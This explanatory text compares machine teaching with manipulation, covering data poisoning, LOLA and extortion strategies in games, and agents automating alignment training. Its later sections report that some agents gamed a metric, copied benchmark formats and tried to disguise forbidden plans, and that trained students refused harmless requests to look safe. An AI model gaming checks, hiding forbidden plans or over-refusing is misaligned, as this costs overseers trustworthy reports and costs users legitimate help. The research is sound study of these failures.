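LOLA's objective has the same two-level structure as machine teaching. Agent 1's policy replaces the teaching examples, agent 2's learning step replaces the student's algorithm, and agent 1's own reward replaces the distance from a target. Both objectives include the student's welfare only if the teacher wants it.

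This is why machine teaching also describes data poisoning, as in the earlier case of the spam filter. Zhu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

> choose δ to minimise ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖ + η‖δ‖, where θ̂ = A(D + δ)

D is the original data, δ is the change to it, and A(D + δ) is what the student learns from the altered data. The attacker chooses θ\* and now minimizes the size of the change, because a small change is harder to notice. In the earlier example with numbers up to 100, labelling 30 "no" and 31 "yes" teaches the wrong rule as fast as 62 and 63 teach the right one. In *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2024) tested one procedure both for correcting a student's errors and for causing errors that benefit the teacher.

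A teacher's honesty doesn't determine whether it helps or harms its student. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, which must label every example correctly, from a lying one. The student in the number example would be safe with an honest teacher, since correct labels never rule out the correct rule. But the teacher that showed y = 2 to a student that underestimates used a false example to teach the truth, and Saha and colleagues' teacher lowered its student's accuracy with ordinary explanations, just by choosing where to give them.

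### Limits on the teacher's power

A teacher that has an exact goal for what a student should learn may still be unable to teach it quickly. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many steps a teacher needs if it teaches through rewards. The teacher has complete information about the student's algorithm and current values. The table covers the hardest cases.

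| What the teacher controls | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Rewards, situations and the student's actions | S |
| Rewards and situations | S(A − 1) |
| Rewards, and which possible situation comes next | order of S × A × H × (1/(1 − ε))^D |
| Rewards only | order of S × A × H × (1/((1 − ε)p))^D |

S is the number of situations, A the number of actions in each, and H the length of an episode. D is the number of moves it takes to reach the most remote situation, ε is the probability that the student departs from the action it rates highest, and p is the smallest probability of any possible change of situation.

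With 100 situations and four actions, the most powerful teacher needs 100 steps. If the student chooses its own actions, the teacher needs 300. Zhang and colleagues call this freedom of choice "free will", but it does little to protect the student from a teacher who controls all the consequences of those choices.

The requirement grows exponentially with distance when the teacher has to lead the student to a remote situation before it can teach anything there. A single random move may send the student off course, and the student then has to wait for the next episode to try again. With ε = 0.2, the factor (1/(1 − ε))^D is about 9 for a situation ten moves away and about 70,000 for one fifty moves away. The random exploration that protects a student from a harmful teacher therefore slows down a helpful one just as much. These are worst cases, and many environments have shortcuts that make teaching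 easier.

Shapers also fail when they misjudge how their opponent learns. LOLA assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when the opponent is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without having to adapt in return. This mistaken assumption did no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but it led to very low scores in Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, where each player loses 100 points in a crash. A LOLA agent tends to drive straight on to make its opponent swerve. It scored 0.94 against an ordinary learner, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each.

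Shaping also works less well when an agent has incomplete knowledge of its opponent's policy. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a game where two agents collect coloured coins, and an agent that takes a coin of the other's colour makes the other lose points. When LOLA agents could read each other's weights, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. When they had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour.

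### Telling teaching from manipulation

The mathematics is the same for teaching and manipulation, so distinguishing them requires other criteria. Three reasonable ones are whether the influence serves the learner's interest, whether it is open, and whether the learner can refuse it.

The learner's interest is easiest to measure in the prisoner's dilemma, by comparing its score with what it would have got without the shaper. LOLA meets the criterion of leaving the learner better off, because it raised the ordinary learner's score from −1.99 to −1.54, but M-FOS does not. For extortion, the result depends on the comparison, because a victim that gets −1.4 has done better than it would have with another ordinary learner, but worse than the −1 it would have got from a partner using tit-for-tat. A strict version of the criterion would test whether the teacher kept a benefit that it could have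 shared while giving up little. In this example, the extortioner gained only 0.2 points over mutual cooperation, while its victim lost 0.4.

Openness means that the learner knows someone is trying to influence it, and how. Zhu and colleagues note that most work on machine teaching assumes a student that doesn't expect to be taught. Tit-for-tat could easily be disclosed, since it works better the sooner the other player understands it. M-FOS relies on an opponent that treats it as fixed, so disclosure would probably spoil its alternating strategy against an ordinary learner. But extortion can survive at least partial disclosure. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned a computer program more than generosity did when the game was long and the people playing against it knew it was a computer. Knowing this is still less than knowing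 the program's strategy. Openness may also make outcomes worse, since Weis and colleagues' agents ended up defecting when they were told at the start whom they were playing.

Any player in this game can guarantee itself at least −2 by defecting. The ordinary learner still scored −2.14 against M-FOS, because its learning rule kept leading it back to cooperation. To refuse in practice, a learner therefore has to notice a bad arrangement and hold out against it, even if its score drops in the short term. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies of this kind can bring about fairness and cooperation. Piche and colleagues' reciprocating agents have some of this ability, since they stop cooperating with a greedy partner and resume when it cooperates.

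By these criteria, a player who openly uses tit-for-tat is teaching, and M-FOS is manipulating the ordinary learner. LOLA's treatment of the same learner falls in between, because the learner ends up better off but has no information about LOLA's steering and no way to object to it.

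## AI agents that design the training of other models

SOAR's teacher wrote exercises, but a fixed algorithm decided how the student trained on them. An AI agent that designs a student's whole training can also choose the error that training reduces and how the student's weights change. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents design training to correct ten alignment failures, which are ways of behaving that a model's developers don't want. The failures included deception, sycophancy, hallucination (making claims that a given source doesn't support) and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

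Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The students were open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The agents started from a survey of earlier research that other AI agents had compiled. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the student and received a score. All five could see one another's scores and code. The agents' weights never changed, so whatever they learned about teaching came from these shared results and their notes.

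| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Which failure to correct, and in which student | People |
| Which tests to use, and how to combine them into a score | People |
| Length of training (about 30 minutes on one GPU) | People |
| Training objective | Agents |
| Training data, built from scratch or picked from public collections | Agents |
| Other changes, such as shifting the student's internal activity | Agents |
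| Which earlier results to build on | Agents |

People also barred the agents from using any test questions and from training the student on text written by the agents themselves or by any larger model. Without the second rule, an agent could have succeeded through ordinary distillation.

### Scoring a method

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated

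> share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student that passes 40% of a test before training and 70% afterwards has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. A method that brings no improvement on just one benchmark scores zero overall.

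This reward is grounded in the student's measured improvement on the benchmarks, which are proxies for how a model behaves in use.

### A lesson in holding to the truth

The agents' best method for deception illustrates what they designed. The student, Gemma-2-2B, correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked directly. It may change its answer if the user offers to tip it for saying what they want to hear, or asks it to continue a document that gives the capital as Sydney.

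The agent's method collects the student's answers to plain questions and trains the student to give the same answers under pressure. That alone could teach the student to ignore anything added to a question, including a harmless formatting request. The method therefore includes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement planted in them is true. The student learns to correct the false statement and build on the true one. Other examples teach it to keep following ordinary formatting instructions.

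Nearly three quarters of the 1,601 methods in the study used the student's own text in this way. The agents set up situations in which the student could learn from its better answers how to improve its worse ones.

In a separate test on sycophancy, the training method mattered more than the choice of examples. When agents could choose any permitted data but had to train the student by plain imitation of example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. This rose to 18.7% when they could also train the student to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% when they could use any training method. The best unrestricted method first made the copy less sycophantic by shifting its internal activity, then used it as a teacher. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, but the differences are large.

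### Compared with 28 researchers

For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the student on another benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the people closed 20%, but the paper's appendix gives 82% for the agents' best method.

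The comparison strongly favours the agents, because the people never saw a result. Each human idea got one attempt, with three training runs to reduce the effect of chance, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The geometric mean also heavily penalises first attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on the student's general abilities.

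The best human idea for deception and the agents' method were both based on training the student towards its own honest answers, so much of the difference may have come from repeated testing. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people then refine them. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference in 30 runs, compared with 30 runs in which they chose their own direction.

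In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already given agents the narrower problem of finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap to a model trained on correct labels, at a cost of about $18,000.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model teach a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best dataset, which had only about 2,400 examples, brought the student to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet had spent those hours working to raise the student's score on this same audit, so the comparison is probably too favorable to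 the student.

### Side effects

In the main experiment, each team's score covered only one failure, so a method that reduced sycophancy could have made the student more deceptive without losing points. Chen and colleagues also checked general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions, and they rejected any method that clearly lowered one of them.

That check could miss sizeable losses because each test had only a few hundred questions, and a fall had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. The student's score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The winning method against reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants) also lowered the student's mathematics score by 10 points. Students often became safer on the tested failure but somewhat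 less useful, and the pass mark alone would not show the loss.

Chen and colleagues also did two longer runs, on models with 32 and 72 billion weights, that scored each method on ten failures together. The list of failures was slightly different and included harmful advice and emotional reliance. Correcting one failure rarely made another much worse. The main side effect was that students refused more harmless requests. A model can easily look safe by refusing, so the researchers had set a limit on these refusals in advance. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but broke this limit, and the best method that passed every check reached 21.6. On the larger model, all 12 rejected methods that outscored the winner had made the student refuse too much.

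The researchers caught this shortcut because they knew to look for it. Language-model tutors took the same kind of shortcut when they gave answers away.

### Why the failure must be "well-characterized"

Chen and colleagues' post about this work, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title describes the result better because it leaves out "reliably" and calls the failures "well-characterized". The agents need a score to improve, so someone must already know what the failure looks like and have a test that detects it.

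Chen and colleagues chose students that failed often enough to measure, but not so completely that they might lack the underlying ability. Every benchmark score before training had to be between 5% and 90%. Rare failures don't meet this condition, and new kinds of failure may have no test at all. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a test with 200 conversations has only a 2% chance of catching it, so almost every training method would appear equally good.

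Even a well-defined failure can have more than one cause. The researchers treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms. They chose the hidden deception test to cover lying under pressure, so a good result on it provides little evidence about lying on instruction.

People therefore still make the decision that matters most for the final teaching goal. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that in automated safety research generally, people have to decide which measures are worth raising and why. Supervision can be hard even when there is a metric. In one run described in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

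The harder cases are those where nobody can write a dependable test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research on such questions can contain systematic errors that both people and agents overlook, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. Chen and colleagues' results are not evidence against this concern, because the researchers chose problems where tests could determine which method worked.

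### Judging a proposal before running it

Trying 150 methods is practical when each takes half an hour. Some failures may appear only when a model works for days, so testing each proposed fix would take far longer. It would help if people or models could pick out good proposals before testing them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety experiments an experienced researcher preferred. These proposals are a broader category than plans for training a student. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

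To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, each answering a research question. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if a researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

Because of this selection, the 77% figure describes the clearest cases. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons, which is close to chance. Discussion raised agreement to 68% where the researcher felt strongly confident, but left it near chance elsewhere. On a typical pair of proposals, experienced people may therefore agree little more often than they would by chance.

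The models did poorly even on the clear cases. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range. None of the other 18 models was distinguishable from chance. Some changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its research question, despite instructions not to. In their post about *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, the researchers report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score was 60%, it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, so part of the weakness may be easy to correct.

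A commenter objected that the people had discussed their judgements and the models had not. One of the researchers agreed that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of people after a discussion. A more basic limit is that the labels record preferences, so a model could match every label and still be unable to tell which proposal would work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares models' proposals with the work that researchers went on to publish. The proposals matched the broad directions of that work but fell far behind in their concrete approaches.

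Models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent ran them. After each result, the model could choose what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with an estimated 2.3 times less computing (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4). Together with Chen and colleagues' results, this suggests that current agents find good training methods mainly by testing them, and that their approval of an untested plan is weak evidence that it will work.

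### Checking what the student learned

If nobody can judge a plan reliably in advance, examining the student afterwards matters more. The best-supported check is a test that the teacher neither wrote nor used to guide training. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, which on its own would suggest that the problem was mostly solved. But the method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark, and on a third the student got worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

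Using several benchmarks made this less likely, but the winning deception method still improved less in a separate audit. The researchers ran the audit with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios to draw out bad behaviour and a judge scores the worst of it from 1 to 10. The method lowered the score from 7.5 to about 5.7, roughly 28% of the possible improvement, compared with 82% on the agents' own benchmarks. A method from the middle of the ranking did just as well in the audit. The auditor and judge were also Claude models, so they may miss some of the same problems as the agents.

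It also helps to compare the student with a model that never had the lessons. One low-ranked deception method had a slightly positive benchmark score, but its student scored 8.1 in the audit, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. The 8.1 alone would have looked disappointing, but it would not have shown that the student did worse than a model with no lessons.

To tell which part of the training caused a change, researchers need a control model trained for just as long on ordinary material, like the control students in the experiments on subliminal learning, rather than an untrained model. With this control, they could tell, for example, whether the lessons caused the fall in instruction-following or whether any half-hour of training would have done so.

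Records of where training data came from can reveal problems that aren't visible in the data itself. If a record shows that a list of numbers came from a misaligned model, that is a reason to discard the list, even if the numbers look harmless. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each agent had to list its data sources and describe its method before training. An AI monitor compared the description with the code and rejected methods that didn't match. The researchers later found ten methods whose training data imitated a benchmark's format, and eight cases where an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. These attempts show why an agent's own account needs checking, but the experiment doesn't show how much harm the records prevented.

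The records should also include which person or model selected the data. Hu and colleagues passed on traits by using a model to select examples from an existing collection, and a record that listed only the collection would not have shown that a model chose the examples. Chen and colleagues' agents also selected public data, which they used in 88% of their methods.

Unnoticed traits should be less likely to pass between a teacher and a student if they are built on different base models. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed far more weakly between different models, but sometimes passed even between models from different families.

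Some evidence also supports using a different base model for checking. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes work by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. They built one oracle on a model fixated on Italian food and another on a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle often missed its own base model's fixation but caught the other model's. A separate checker may also be easier to arrange than a separate teacher, because most of Chen and colleagues' methods taught the student partly from its own answers.
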